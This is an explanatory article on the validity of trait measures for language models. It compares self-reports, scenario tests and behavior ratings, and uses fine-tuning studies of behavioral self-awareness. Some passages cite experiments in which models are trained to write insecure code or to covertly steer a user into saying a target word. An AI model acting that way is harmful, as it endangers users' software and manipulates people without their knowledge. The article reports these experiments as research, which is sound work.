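# Intervention covariance as validity evidence for language model trait measures

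## Trait questionnaires, scenario tests and the behavior they are meant to predict

Large language models differ in how they respond to users. One model refuses more requests than another, or advises a user to act immediately when another advises waiting. Psychologists describe such differences between people as traits, and in the last few years researchers have used psychological instruments to score language models on traits such as empathy, impulsiveness and sexism. These scores are useful only if they are valid, meaning that they measure the traits they are meant to measure.

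One way to test validity is to change a model on purpose and see whether its score and its behavior change together. Intervention covariance is the covariance between the change in score and the change in behavior across several such interventions. The more common method is to compare different models, and its results have been mostly discouraging and hard to interpret.

Researchers hope a trait score captures a disposition, which is a model's standing tendency to act in a certain way across situations of a certain kind. The evidence comes in several forms, which are easy to confuse because nearly all of it is text. A self-report is a model's answer to a question about what it is like or what it does, such as a numerical rating of how far it agrees with the statement "I am quick to express an opinion". A scenario test, which psychologists call a situational judgment test, describes a situation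 with courses of action, and the researcher scores which one the model chooses or recommends. A behavior measure is an independent record of conduct, such as readers' ratings of a model's ordinary replies, that researchers use to check a self-report or a scenario score.

### From a questionnaire statement to a scenario

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) presents a scenario test built from human questionnaires, in which every scenario is based on a self-report statement. The framework, STAR, starts from 260 published statements and covers empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.

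A person who agrees with a questionnaire item about planning claims to be future oriented. The researchers turn such claims into statements about advice, in this case "I recommend that a person should be future oriented." A language model then writes a message from an imagined user who has savings and could either pay as much as possible into a pension for some years or spend a year traveling while still young. Recommending the pension supports the statement, and recommending the year of travel opposes it.

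Rewording the items as statements about what the user should do removes an ambiguity. Suppose a model tends to take another person's perspective, and a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. The model could take the user's perspective and recommend sleep, or take the friend's and recommend helping. Statements about reflexes (sweating when anxious) or abilities (spotting liars) have no advisory version, and dropping such items left only 155 of the 260.

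Taubenfeld and colleagues generated 16 scenarios for each surviving statement, 2,480 in all. Three people checked each scenario, and it was kept only if all three agreed that it posed a real dilemma and that its two actions gave opposite evidence about the statement. This left 2,262 scenarios. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the team paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%. For each scenario, ten more people then recorded which action they preferred.

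Each model under test receives the user's message with instructions to reply in at most two sentences and recommend exactly one of the two actions. It answers in its own words, and a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, matches the answer to one of the actions or to neither. The researchers checked 100 of the judge's labels by hand and agreed with all of them. They collected 20 answers per scenario from each of 25 models. A model's trait score is the share of its answers that express the trait. Advice to take the year off counts toward impulsiveness because the source questionnaires treat putting the present before the future as part of that trait.

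For the self-reports, each model rated its agreement with the advising statements on a seven-point scale. The comparison used only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of the human annotators agreed, because a model may give the obvious answer to an easy case regardless of its general tendency. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. A model's rank on self-report often did not predict its rank on the scenarios. Within individual models, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably accompany more frequent matching advice, and for several traits the trend was reversed.

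The impulsiveness contrast is limited evidence against the questionnaire, because the middle of an agreement scale isn't equivalent to a 50% rate of impulsive advice, and that rate depends on how tempting the scenario writer made the impulsive option. The failure to rank the models is harder to dismiss, though Taubenfeld and colleagues show it in plots without a correlation coefficient. In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, their summary for Google Research's website, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) claim only "potential limitations" in the validity of direct self-report.

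They call the scenario answers "revealed behavior". This is partly fair, because giving advice is part of what an assistant does, and a user who insists on a clear recommendation would get a similar answer. But the answers come from a written test with a forced choice, and a model that recommends an action in text may not take it when it has tools to act with. The self-reports and scenario answers don't match, so they cannot both be good guides to the same disposition. Without a separate record of conduct, the study cannot show which of them is at fault.

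### What scenario tests measure in people

Employers have long used scenario tests to choose staff, and the scores predict job performance moderately well, with correlations of .26 and .34 in two meta-analyses after statistical corrections. It is less clear why the tests work. *Situational Judgment Tests* (Lievens and Motowidlo, 2015) argues that they involve little judgment of situations. It cites an experiment in which Krumm and colleagues removed the situations from a teamwork test and showed respondents only the answer options. For 71% of the items, this made no difference to how many people found the correct solution, and total scores differed by only about 3 points out of 30.

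Respondents seem to draw instead on general knowledge of which traits are effective. In *Implicit policies about relations between personality traits and behavioral effectiveness*, Motowidlo, Hooper and Jackson (2006) called this an implicit trait policy, meaning an implicit belief about how expressing a trait affects the success of an action. Someone who believes that friendliness works will rate the friendlier options as more effective, whatever the situation. These beliefs are only loosely related to the respondent's own personality. Lievens and Motowidlo report that people who described themselves as agreeable or extraverted tended to hold the corresponding policy, but the link was not significant for conscientiousness. In other studies, people whose policies favored helpful action also behaved more helpfully in role-plays. So a human scenario score can predict conduct, but it does so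 through a belief about what works, which a person can hold without having the trait.

The wording of a scenario test's instruction affects what the test measures. "What should one do?" tests knowledge of effective conduct, and a respondent can answer well while habitually doing something else. An answer to "What would you do?" is closer to a self-report, because respondents have to predict their own behavior. STAR uses the "should" form, since its imagined users want advice. The distinction matters even more for language models because their training text is full of advice, so a sensible recommendation may reflect little more than knowledge of what people consider sensible.

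The same caution applies to TRAIT, a test of 8,000 scenario items that Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) present in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*. They started from 71 questionnaire items on eight traits: the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). They used GPT-4 to expand these items into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then to write five scenarios for each description, drawing on a large database of everyday situations. For example, "I'm outgoing and sociable" becomes a scenario in which a user walks to clear their head and finds that inviting friends spoils the peace. Two of the four options suit a highly extraverted respondent and two suit an introverted one.

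Models refused about 3% of TRAIT's questions, compared with about half of the open-ended questions from the human questionnaires. To check validity, Lee and colleagues prompted models to have a high or low level of a trait and counted how often the score moved in the right direction. It did so in 77.5% of cases for the Big Five scenarios, compared with 45% for the Big Five Inventory, a standard human questionnaire. This tests whether the score responds to an instruction, but it includes no record of what the model does outside the test.

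Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Measure what Matters*. They wrote police scenarios with six options, one for each of the six HEXACO personality traits, and gave them to models playing various police officers. The scores were stable across runs, and they predicted results on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, and EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, better than questionnaire-style prompting did. This agreement is encouraging, but both benchmarks are also sets of test questions, so it doesn't show that the scores predict behavior outside tests. The main results also come from one small model, Gemma-3-4b.

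### Self-reports against independent records

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared models' scores on human questionnaires with their behavior on tasks that people give to chatbots. They paired a sexism inventory with reference letters for men and women, a racism scale with housing recommendations for Black and white users, and a morality questionnaire with advice on real dilemmas. Across 17 models, the scores did not match behavior. For sexism and racism, some of the correlations were negative, meaning that models with worse test scores tended to behave better. The questionnaires did correlate with each other as theory predicts, so that kind of agreement does not guarantee that a questionnaire predicts behavior.

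A defender of self-report could reply that psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, and that language models may not differ from one another in the ways people do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this reply with 300 new items about language model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Of these, 240 are direct statements and 60 are short scenarios. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

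Factor analysis, which identifies items whose scores rise and fall together, produced five groups of direct statements: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The instrument is excellent by internal standards. Cronbach's alpha, an index of how consistent the items in a group are, was at least .93 out of a maximum of 1 for every factor, and the factors reappeared almost unchanged in a second batch of runs.

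To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five traits, and three judge models rated all 2,500, except that no judge rated replies from its own developer's models. The correlations below are across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge ratings | Human and judge ratings |
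|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Humans and judge models broadly agree on how the tested models behave, but the tested models' self-reports are almost unrelated to their behavior. The mean correlation is .09 (95% CI −.07 to .18).

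Noise in the human ratings cannot account for all of this. Unreliable measurement limits any observed correlation to about $\sqrt{r_{xx}r_{yy}}$, where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Contreras estimates this limit at .55 to .78, depending on the factor. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings of the five factors, yet the correlation between self-reports and ratings was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while readers rated it a little above average. Verbosity is the partial exception, although self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

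In the responsiveness row, self-report correlates .53 with judge models' ratings but only .18 with human readers' ratings of the same replies, so a researcher who had used only judge models would have concluded that the self-report worked. Contreras also found that the models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on scenario items about the same topics, with a mean correlation of −.067. The scenario items asked for the response the model "would be most likely to give", but this wording did not make the two formats agree. Contreras leaves open the possibility that prompts in survey form bring out a manner of responding specific to surveys.

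### Why comparing models does not settle the question

These correlations use one data point per model, and there are few models. With 25 independent points, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significantly different from zero at the usual 5% level. The correlation for verbosity is .40, right at that threshold, with an interval from −.18 to .70. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

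The points are not independent either. Several developers contribute multiple models that share training data and methods, so the effective sample is smaller than 25. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor changed almost completely. Jung and colleagues decline to compute alpha or run a factor analysis because, they argue, nobody knows what a proper sample of language models would be. Test developers can sample people from a population, but the available models are only those that a few companies chose to build and release.

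Testing more models would not solve the problem that models differ in many ways at once, including size, training text and the feedback their developers gave them. If larger models both described themselves as more considerate and gave more considerate advice, the two measures would correlate across models even if they were unrelated within any single model. Size did matter in the STAR data, where models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often matched a clear human consensus at rates barely above chance, and larger ones did much better. Differences in how models use a rating scale can also hide a true link between self-report and behavior.

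Comparing a model with an altered version of itself removes most of these differences. The experimenter knows what changed, but now has to ask whether the alteration affected the score and the behavior through the disposition or by some separate route. Experimenters mainly use three kinds of intervention.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a new, usually much smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so the effects persist across conversations.

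A system prompt is text that an operator places before the conversation, usually to set the model's role or rules. A persona system prompt describes a character for the model to play, such as an impulsive adviser. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no effect on conversations that don't include it.

Activation steering changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally while generating text. The experimenter picks a direction $v$ associated with a trait and replaces the activations $h$ at some layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The weights and the visible prompt stay the same. If $\alpha$ is too large, the output can become incoherent.

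## How joint movement under intervention bears on validity

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model to give impulsive advice, and the model then rates itself as more impulsive on a questionnaire than before. The self-report and the behavior have moved together. Whether this is evidence that the questionnaire is valid depends on what validity means and on what else could have changed the answers.

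### Validity as a causal claim

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A bathroom scale meets both conditions for weight, because people have weight and a heavier person compresses the spring further. Correlation is not part of the definition, since two measures can correlate for many reasons. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to examine how the attribute produces the score rather than how it relates to other attributes.

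An experimenter who could raise and lower a disposition and watch the score would be testing the causal condition directly. Interventions on language models come close, but they change a model's weights, input or activations, and can change the disposition only through these. The behavior measure provides the evidence that the disposition changed. In ordinary test validation, by contrast, job performance or exam grades are usually what the test is supposed to predict.

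Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give experimental change a smaller role. They hold that validating a test means stating a network of laws that connect the trait to other traits and to observable conduct, then checking whether the test results fit. Experiments are one source of evidence, alongside differences between groups, correlations between tests, correlations among a test's items, and observation of how people work through the questions. They consider a retest after an experimental intervention more powerful than a retest after uncontrolled experiences. In one of their examples, Porteus found that brain surgery disrupted patients' performance on his maze test but not on conventional verbal tests, and argued that the maze was the better measure of planning. His argument works only if the surgery impaired planning, and support for that claim has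 to come from the rest of the network.

The two accounts also differ on how much a positive result shows. In the slides *The importance of ideas*, Newton notes that a test can be valid under the causal account and still be useless for measuring. A score that barely moves when a disposition changes greatly would count as valid. Cronbach and Meehl ask researchers to state the degree of validity as definitely as they can, which is closer to what users of trait scores need to know.

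The condition that the attribute exists is contentious for language models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares a personality test on a language model to a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may return a number although the robot has no pulse. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) makes a similar point about the item "I worry about the future". Anxiety in people presupposes a persistent self and an experience of time, and nobody has established either for current models.

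Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, avoid the problem by defining a construct in a language model as a systematic pattern in its responses, with no claim about an underlying state. This is a reasonable way to describe outputs, but it gives up the causal account, because a summary of responses that include the test answers can't cause those answers. Attributing a disposition to a model assumes less than attributing human anxiety to it, but more than a pattern of answers. It requires a feature of the model that lasts as long as the intervention, produces a certain kind of conduct in many situations, and could also influence test answers.

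Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that measurement models of differences between individuals do not apply to the individual person, so a causal conclusion about one individual requires a model of processes within that individual. A score that distinguishes 25 language models may therefore reveal nothing about what would happen if one of them changed, which is a further reason to change a single model instead of comparing many. Conversely, a score could follow every change in one model and still rank different models wrongly if they use the rating scale differently.

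### The covariance and its four terms

Let $\Delta T_i$ be the change in test score that intervention $i$ produces, and $\Delta B_i$ the change in the behavior measure, both relative to the unmodified model. A simple linear model is

$$\Delta T_i = a\,d_i + s_i, \qquad \Delta B_i = b\,d_i + e_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the change in disposition, and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of its effects on the score and on behavior. The direct paths $s_i$ and $e_i$ are effects of the intervention on the score and on behavior that bypass the disposition. If a system prompt describes the model as impulsive, the model may agree with "I am impulsive" because the words match, which is part of $s_i$. If the prompt also requires one-sentence replies, readers may find the advice hasty, which is part of $e_i$. The causal account requires that the disposition exists and that $a$ is not zero.

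The equation for the score follows from a standard measurement model, which Sühr and colleagues write as $X = \alpha + \lambda\xi + \varepsilon$. The score $X$ is an intercept plus the trait level $\xi$ times a loading $\lambda$, plus noise. Subtracting the unmodified model's score from the modified model's cancels the intercept if it is the same in both. If the intervention shifted the intercept, that shift remains in $s_i$, as does the effect of any change in the loading. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of scores in both. A direct path from the intervention to the score is therefore a failure of measurement invariance between a model and its modified version.

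Multiplying out the two equations gives the covariance across interventions:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta T,\Delta B)=ab\operatorname{Var}(d)+a\operatorname{Cov}(d,e)+b\operatorname{Cov}(s,d)+\operatorname{Cov}(s,e).$$

A validity claim depends on the term $ab\operatorname{Var}(d)$, because that term comes from the disposition changing both the score and the behavior. It is zero if the score doesn't depend on the disposition, or if the interventions all change the disposition by the same amount.

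The term $a\operatorname{Cov}(d,e)$ appears when interventions that change the disposition more also have larger direct effects on behavior. It distorts the size of the covariance, but it can arise only if $a$ is not zero, so it does not make an invalid test look valid.

The other two terms can do that. The term $b\operatorname{Cov}(s,d)$ is positive when the interventions that change the disposition most also have the largest direct effects on the answers. For example, a strongly worded persona prompt might make a model act more impulsively and also supply the words for its self-description. The term $\operatorname{Cov}(s,e)$ can be nonzero without any disposition, as long as an intervention alters the test answers and the behavior by separate routes.

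An invented example shows how large these terms can be. Four persona prompts push a model toward caution or impulsiveness, mildly or strongly. The disposition's effect on behavior is $b = 1$. The model takes two tests, an invalid one ($a = 0$) whose score changes only through the direct path $s$, and a valid one ($a = 1$) with no direct path.

| Prompt | $d$ | $s$ (invalid test) | $e$ | Invalid test's change | Valid test's change | Behavior change |
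|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly cautious | −2 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| Mildly cautious | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Mildly impulsive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strongly impulsive | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

For the invalid test, both terms that contain $a$ are zero. The covariance is 4.0, with 3.5 from $b\operatorname{Cov}(s,d)$ and 0.5 from $\operatorname{Cov}(s,e)$, and the correlation with behavior is .89. The valid test has a smaller covariance, 3.0, and a correlation of .95. Nobody could tell these tests apart with four noisy data points.

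More prompts of the same sort would not distinguish the valid score from the invalid one, because the researcher observes only $\Delta T$ and $\Delta B$. Even the scale of $d$ is arbitrary, since doubling it and halving $a$ and $b$ leaves every prediction unchanged. A fifth intervention would distinguish the scores if it raised the disposition by 2 and had no direct path to either measure. Behavior and the valid score would then rise by 2, while the invalid score would stay the same.

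### Why the direction of change needs separate reporting

Covariance measures whether two sets of changes vary together around their averages, so it ignores any shift that all the interventions share. Suppose four fine-tuning runs push a model toward impulsiveness about equally hard. Its impulsiveness score rises by 9, 11, 9 and 11 points, and its rate of impulsive behavior rises by 19, 19, 21 and 21 points. Every change is large and positive, yet the covariance is zero. The average product of the raw changes is 200, which equals the product of the two means, 10 and 20, and covariance subtracts that product.

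Researchers should therefore also report sign agreement, the share of interventions that move the score and the behavior in the same direction relative to the unmodified model. In this example, all four interventions do.

Checking whether the signs agree can also reveal a misleading covariance. If the score changes are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the behavior changes are −4, −3, −2 and −1, the correlation is perfect, but every intervention raised the score and reduced the behavior. This could happen if all four interventions shared a direct path that made the model more cautious in practice.

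Sign agreement alone is a crude measure because it gives a tiny change the same weight as a large one, so a researcher should first check that each change exceeds the ordinary variation between runs. It is also sensitive to errors in measuring the unmodified model, which shift every change by the same amount. This can flip many signs at once but doesn't affect the covariance.

### Four outcomes, in two directions

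A researcher with only one intervention cannot compute a covariance and has to reason from which measures moved. The conclusion depends on what the intervention targeted. One design changes the model's behavior, for example by fine-tuning it on risky choices, and then gives it the test. The reverse design trains the model to answer the test differently and then measures its behavior.

| What moved | Behavior changed first | Test answers changed first |
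|---|---|---|
| Both | The score may depend on the disposition, or a direct path moved it | The training may have changed the disposition, or reached behavior by a direct path |
| Only the score | A direct path moved the score, or the behavior measure is insensitive | The model learned to answer the test |
| Only the behavior | The score does not follow the disposition, or the behavior changed without it | The training missed its target and had a side effect |
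| Neither | The intervention probably failed | The training failed |

If training changes a model's behavior but leaves its test score unchanged, the result can count heavily against the test, but only if the behavior changed in many situations unlike the training examples. A model that is impulsive only in the format it was trained on may have learned a narrow habit, in which case its score on a good measure of the general disposition should not change. The score may also have stayed the same because it was already at the top of its scale, or because the training had a direct effect on the score that canceled the change, for instance by also teaching the model to deny the trait.

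If only the score moves, the obvious explanation is that the intervention affected the score directly, but the behavior measure may also be faulty. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two supposed measures of a trait disagree, we cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the problem lies in one measure, the other, or the idea of the trait. In their example, people first trusted the thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with what they felt by touch, and it turned out to be far more reliable than touch. A test of a language model could likewise be more accurate than a poor behavior measure, but to argue this a researcher would need another record of the model's behavior that moved with the score.

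When an intervention changes the test answers first, its success moves the score by design, so the informative result is whether behavior also changes. Cronbach and Meehl describe Gulliksen's distinction about coaching in schools. The test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching that raises pupils' scores also improves their schoolwork, but it has poor validity if the coaching improves only their test taking.

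The causal account supports a milder verdict on the second case. Turning the dial on a bathroom scale moves its zero point, but the scale still responds to weight. If a model learns new answers without changing its behavior, $s$ can be large, and that model's score is no longer trustworthy. This result does not show that $a$ is zero in models without such training. Researchers can't always tell which models have had such training, though. Lin gives the example of questionnaire items that appear verbatim in text collected from the web, which may coach a model unintentionally.

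If behavior changes along with the trained answers, the two probably depend on something in common inside the model. This is encouraging, but the causal account requires the disposition to affect the score, and here the change started with the score. We still don't know whether a change in disposition from some other source would show up in the answers.

A self-report and a scenario test each have their own $a$ and $s$, so one intervention can change both the self-report and the behavior without changing the scenario score. Averaging the self-report and scenario scores would hide this difference. The behavior measure also has to come from different outputs than the trait score. Lin observes that studies of language models often use the same text as both the trait measure and the experimental outcome. If a researcher uses a model's scenario answers as both its trait score and its behavior,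 the two are guaranteed to move together.

### Changes that should move a score and changes that should not

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a related test for judge models in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The researchers edited the texts being judged and sorted the edits into construct-preserving interventions, which leave the correct verdict unchanged, and construct-changing interventions, which alter it. For example, putting the claim in a more formal style preserves the correct verdict, while extending it from one river basin to all basins changes it. An edit's size doesn't determine its type, since two new words can change the correct verdict and a rewritten paragraph can leave it the same.

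Chen and colleagues report two numbers for each judge. Invariance, $S$, is the probability that the verdict stays the same under a construct-preserving edit, and sensitivity, $R$, is the probability that it changes under a construct-changing one. Neither is enough alone, because a judge that always gave the same verdict would have perfect invariance, and one that changed its verdict after every edit would have perfect sensitivity. They tested seven judges across four domains, at settings that kept invariance at .90 or above. Invariance was .945 and sensitivity was .319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that should have altered their verdicts.

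The validity check for the scenario test TRAIT, which used prompts for high and low trait levels, covers only sensitivity. Invariance is just as necessary for trait scores, and it often fails. Lin describes an experiment in which Oh and Demberg changed the labels of moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the models' apparent moral preferences reversed. The relabeling is unlikely to have changed the models' morals. In the linear model, a construct-preserving intervention has $d_i = 0$, so the whole change in score is $s_i$ and the whole change in behavior is $e_i$. Such interventions therefore let a researcher measure direct paths in isolation.

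It is hard to know which interventions preserve a disposition. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide which edits changed the correct verdict, required agreement of at least .75, and used separate families of models to write, check and judge the edits. Annotators can read a claim and its evidence, but they can't inspect a model's disposition. Sorting interventions by their effect on the score would be circular, so researchers have to rely on the intervention's content and the record of behavior.

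Researchers can also build respondents whose ranking they know in advance. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a rubric for scoring emotional-support conversations and tried it on "synthetic model organisms", artificial respondents whose scores should differ according to theory. The results confirmed 13 of 16 predictions. This method is old in psychology. Cronbach and Meehl cite Thurstone and Chave, who checked a scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing church members with people who didn't attend.

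A system prompt is an easy way to create respondents with a known ranking on a trait, for example by telling one copy of a model to listen and another to give advice immediately. But the words that fix the ranking may also reappear in the answers, so the prompt can affect the score directly rather than through the trait. Cronbach and Meehl warn that scores for attitude toward the church should not match churchgoing too closely, since the two are only loosely related. Similarly, a score is suspect if it follows the wording of a prompt much more closely than the model's behavior does.

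### Further requirements

Sühr and colleagues borrow a standard from Meehl, who wanted tests to put a theory in "grave danger" of failing. They criticize studies that find human-like personality in a language model because its average scores are close to human averages. Human averages often lie near the middle of the scale, and a model that gives the same answer to every item can also score there once the researcher reverse-scores negatively worded items. Checking whether one persona prompt raises both a trait score and a behavior measure is not a much riskier test. A trait claim implies several other predictions that could fail.

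Opposite interventions should produce opposite shifts. If prompts for caution and for impulsiveness both raise the impulsiveness score, the cause is probably something common to any long prompt. Stronger interventions should also produce larger shifts, at least until the output starts to break down, so experimenters need to report the valid rate (the share of answers that are coherent and scorable) at each strength. Both predictions are worth testing, but the invalid test in the invented example passes them because its direct path reverses and grows along with the disposition.

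Scores on untargeted traits should stay the same, as verbal test scores did in Porteus's patients, but some dispositions may really be linked. If training a model to be impulsive also makes it less honest in practice, its honesty score should fall. A score that changes when the corresponding behavior doesn't is a warning sign about the measure's validity.

A matched control has the same form and strength as the intervention but lacks its trait-relevant content, and it should have no effect. For a persona prompt, the control could be an equally long and vivid character description unrelated to impulsiveness. For activation steering, it could be a random direction of the same size. Any change the control produces estimates the direct path due to form alone, and the researcher can subtract it. Subtraction does not remove any direct path that runs through the content, such as a model repeating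 the word "impulsive" from its prompt.

Researchers can use different kinds of interventions to test whether a model is copying an intervention's content. A model can copy words from a persona prompt into its answers, but it is harder to see how steering would supply words in the same way. If the link between score and behavior holds under both, it is harder to attribute to copying. Researchers can also look for an intervention that never names the trait. Fine-tuning on examples that show a behavior without describing it comes closest, since it gives the model no description to repeat.

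## Training a specific behavior and asking the model to describe it

In January 2025, Betley, Bao and colleagues published *Tell me about yourself*, in which they fine-tuned language models on examples that showed a behavior without describing it. When asked what they were like, the models could describe several of the behaviors they had learned. The researchers called this behavioral self-awareness, the ability of a fine-tuned model to describe a trained behavior without having been trained on descriptions of it or given examples in the prompt.

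### Risky choices without a label

In the simplest of their experiments, as described in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), each training example offered a risky option and a safe one, typically a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed reward. Some models learned to always choose the risky option, and others the safe one. The examples did not label either option as risky or ask the model about itself.

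The researchers then asked the models about their attitude to risk. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one exchange in which they asked "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" and the model answered "Risk-seeking".

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with different questions. They asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety, and had it rate its risk predispositions from 0 to 100. They also told the model that it had been fine-tuned on lottery choices and asked what behavior the training had aimed for. The model could guess the answer to this last question, because it might suppose that people are more likely to train it to gamble than to be careful. Training models in opposite directions guards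 against this, since a fixed guess can be right for only one direction.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible explanations of the original result. The model may have some access to its own tendency, or the training that made it take risks may also have made it describe itself as risk-seeking. In the linear model, the second explanation is a direct path from the training to the self-report, which is part of $s$. The training data contain no statement such as "GPT-4o is risk-seeking" for the model to repeat, so under either explanation, training on conduct alone can change a self-description.

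The finding extends beyond risk. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a model that, after training on insecure code, can state "The code I write is insecure". Betley and colleagues also used a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get another player to say a target word without using the word itself. They then asked the model which word it wanted the user to say.

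### How closely reports follow trained preferences

An answer such as "risk-seeking" gives the direction of a tendency but not its strength. Plunkett and colleagues measured strength by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences with exact numerical values. They invented one type of decision for each of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The two options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, they drew five random weights $w_i$ between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher value of $\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i o_i$, where $o_i$ is the option's normalized score on attribute $i$.

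The researchers trained each model on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, and did not include the weights in the training data. They then had the model make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine making such a decision and report how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

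| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights in the trained model's choices | .84 | .87 |
| Trained model's reported weights and weights in its choices | .54 | .50 |
| Untrained model's reported weights and weights in the trained model's choices | .10 | −.01 |

The models learned the preferences well and reported them moderately well. A correlation of .54 means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variance in the weights estimated from the choices. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, since 50 choices give only a noisy estimate of five weights.

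This experiment comes close to measuring intervention covariance. Fine-tuning instilled 500 random preference weights, and the model's reports varied with its behavior across those weights. The correlations use final weights instead of changes from the untrained model, but the untrained models' reports were almost unrelated to the trained choices. Because the weights were random, a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense can't explain the match between reports and behavior. A direct path from training to the reports remains possible, since the training could have taught the model the choices and the matching reports separately.

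*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports a replication on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Above the smallest size, the models' reports matched their choices better than chance even without any preference training, probably because both drew on common sense. Reports of the random preferences appeared only at 32 billion parameters, and only late in training. In one lightly trained model of that size, which had not been trained to report anything, performance on the choices rose modestly, to 0.92, while the faithfulness of its reports rose sharply, to 0.83.

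Two versions of one model can behave almost alike but differ greatly in how well they describe their behavior. The strength of the link between disposition and self-report, $a$ in the linear model, depends on both the test and the model, so a questionnaire that works on one model could fail on a smaller one or on an earlier version.

### How small a change is enough

Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a model that would produce behavioral self-awareness. They used low-rank adapters, which leave a layer's original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and add the product of two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$. In a rank-1 adapter, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so for an input $x$ the layer computes

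$$h = Wx + \alpha\,(Ax)\,B.$$

Since $Ax$ is a single number, the adapter can change the layer's output only along the direction $B$, by an amount that depends on the input. Activation steering is more constrained, because it adds the same vector for every input.

The team derived one steering vector from the main direction in which the trained adapter changed the activations. They trained another directly, adjusting it until the model produced the desired completions. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behavior. "Ring" and "spring" are target words in Make Me Say.

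| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 1.00 | .82 | .72 | .68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | .85 | .66 | .56 |
| Steering vector from the adapter | 1.00 | .76 | .64 | .53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | .87 | .66 | .61 |

A rank-1 adapter on one layer did about as well as the large adapter, except in the word game. The comparison slightly favors the rank-1 adapter, because the researchers report its best layer for each task. They describe the steering vectors as recovering nearly all of the training's "behavioral effect", but these scores come from the model's answers to questions about itself, not from new lottery choices or new code. The table shows that a small change to the model can shift its self-reports, but not how much its behavior changed as well.

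Wang and colleagues repeated the risk experiment on Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vectors that a single-layer adapter added to the activations. The vectors pointed in nearly the same direction for training examples and for an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For a model trained to avoid risk, the vocabulary items closest to that direction included "cautious" and words for "reduction" in several languages. A vector trained only to produce the target choices also produced the matching self-description. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the concept of risk, and that training finds a direction that pushes everything the model does toward or away from that concept. If so, the choices and the self-description share a cause inside the model, as a valid self-report requires. It is still unclear whether a general push toward the concept of risk amounts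 to a disposition to take risks.

### Separate domains and a general trait

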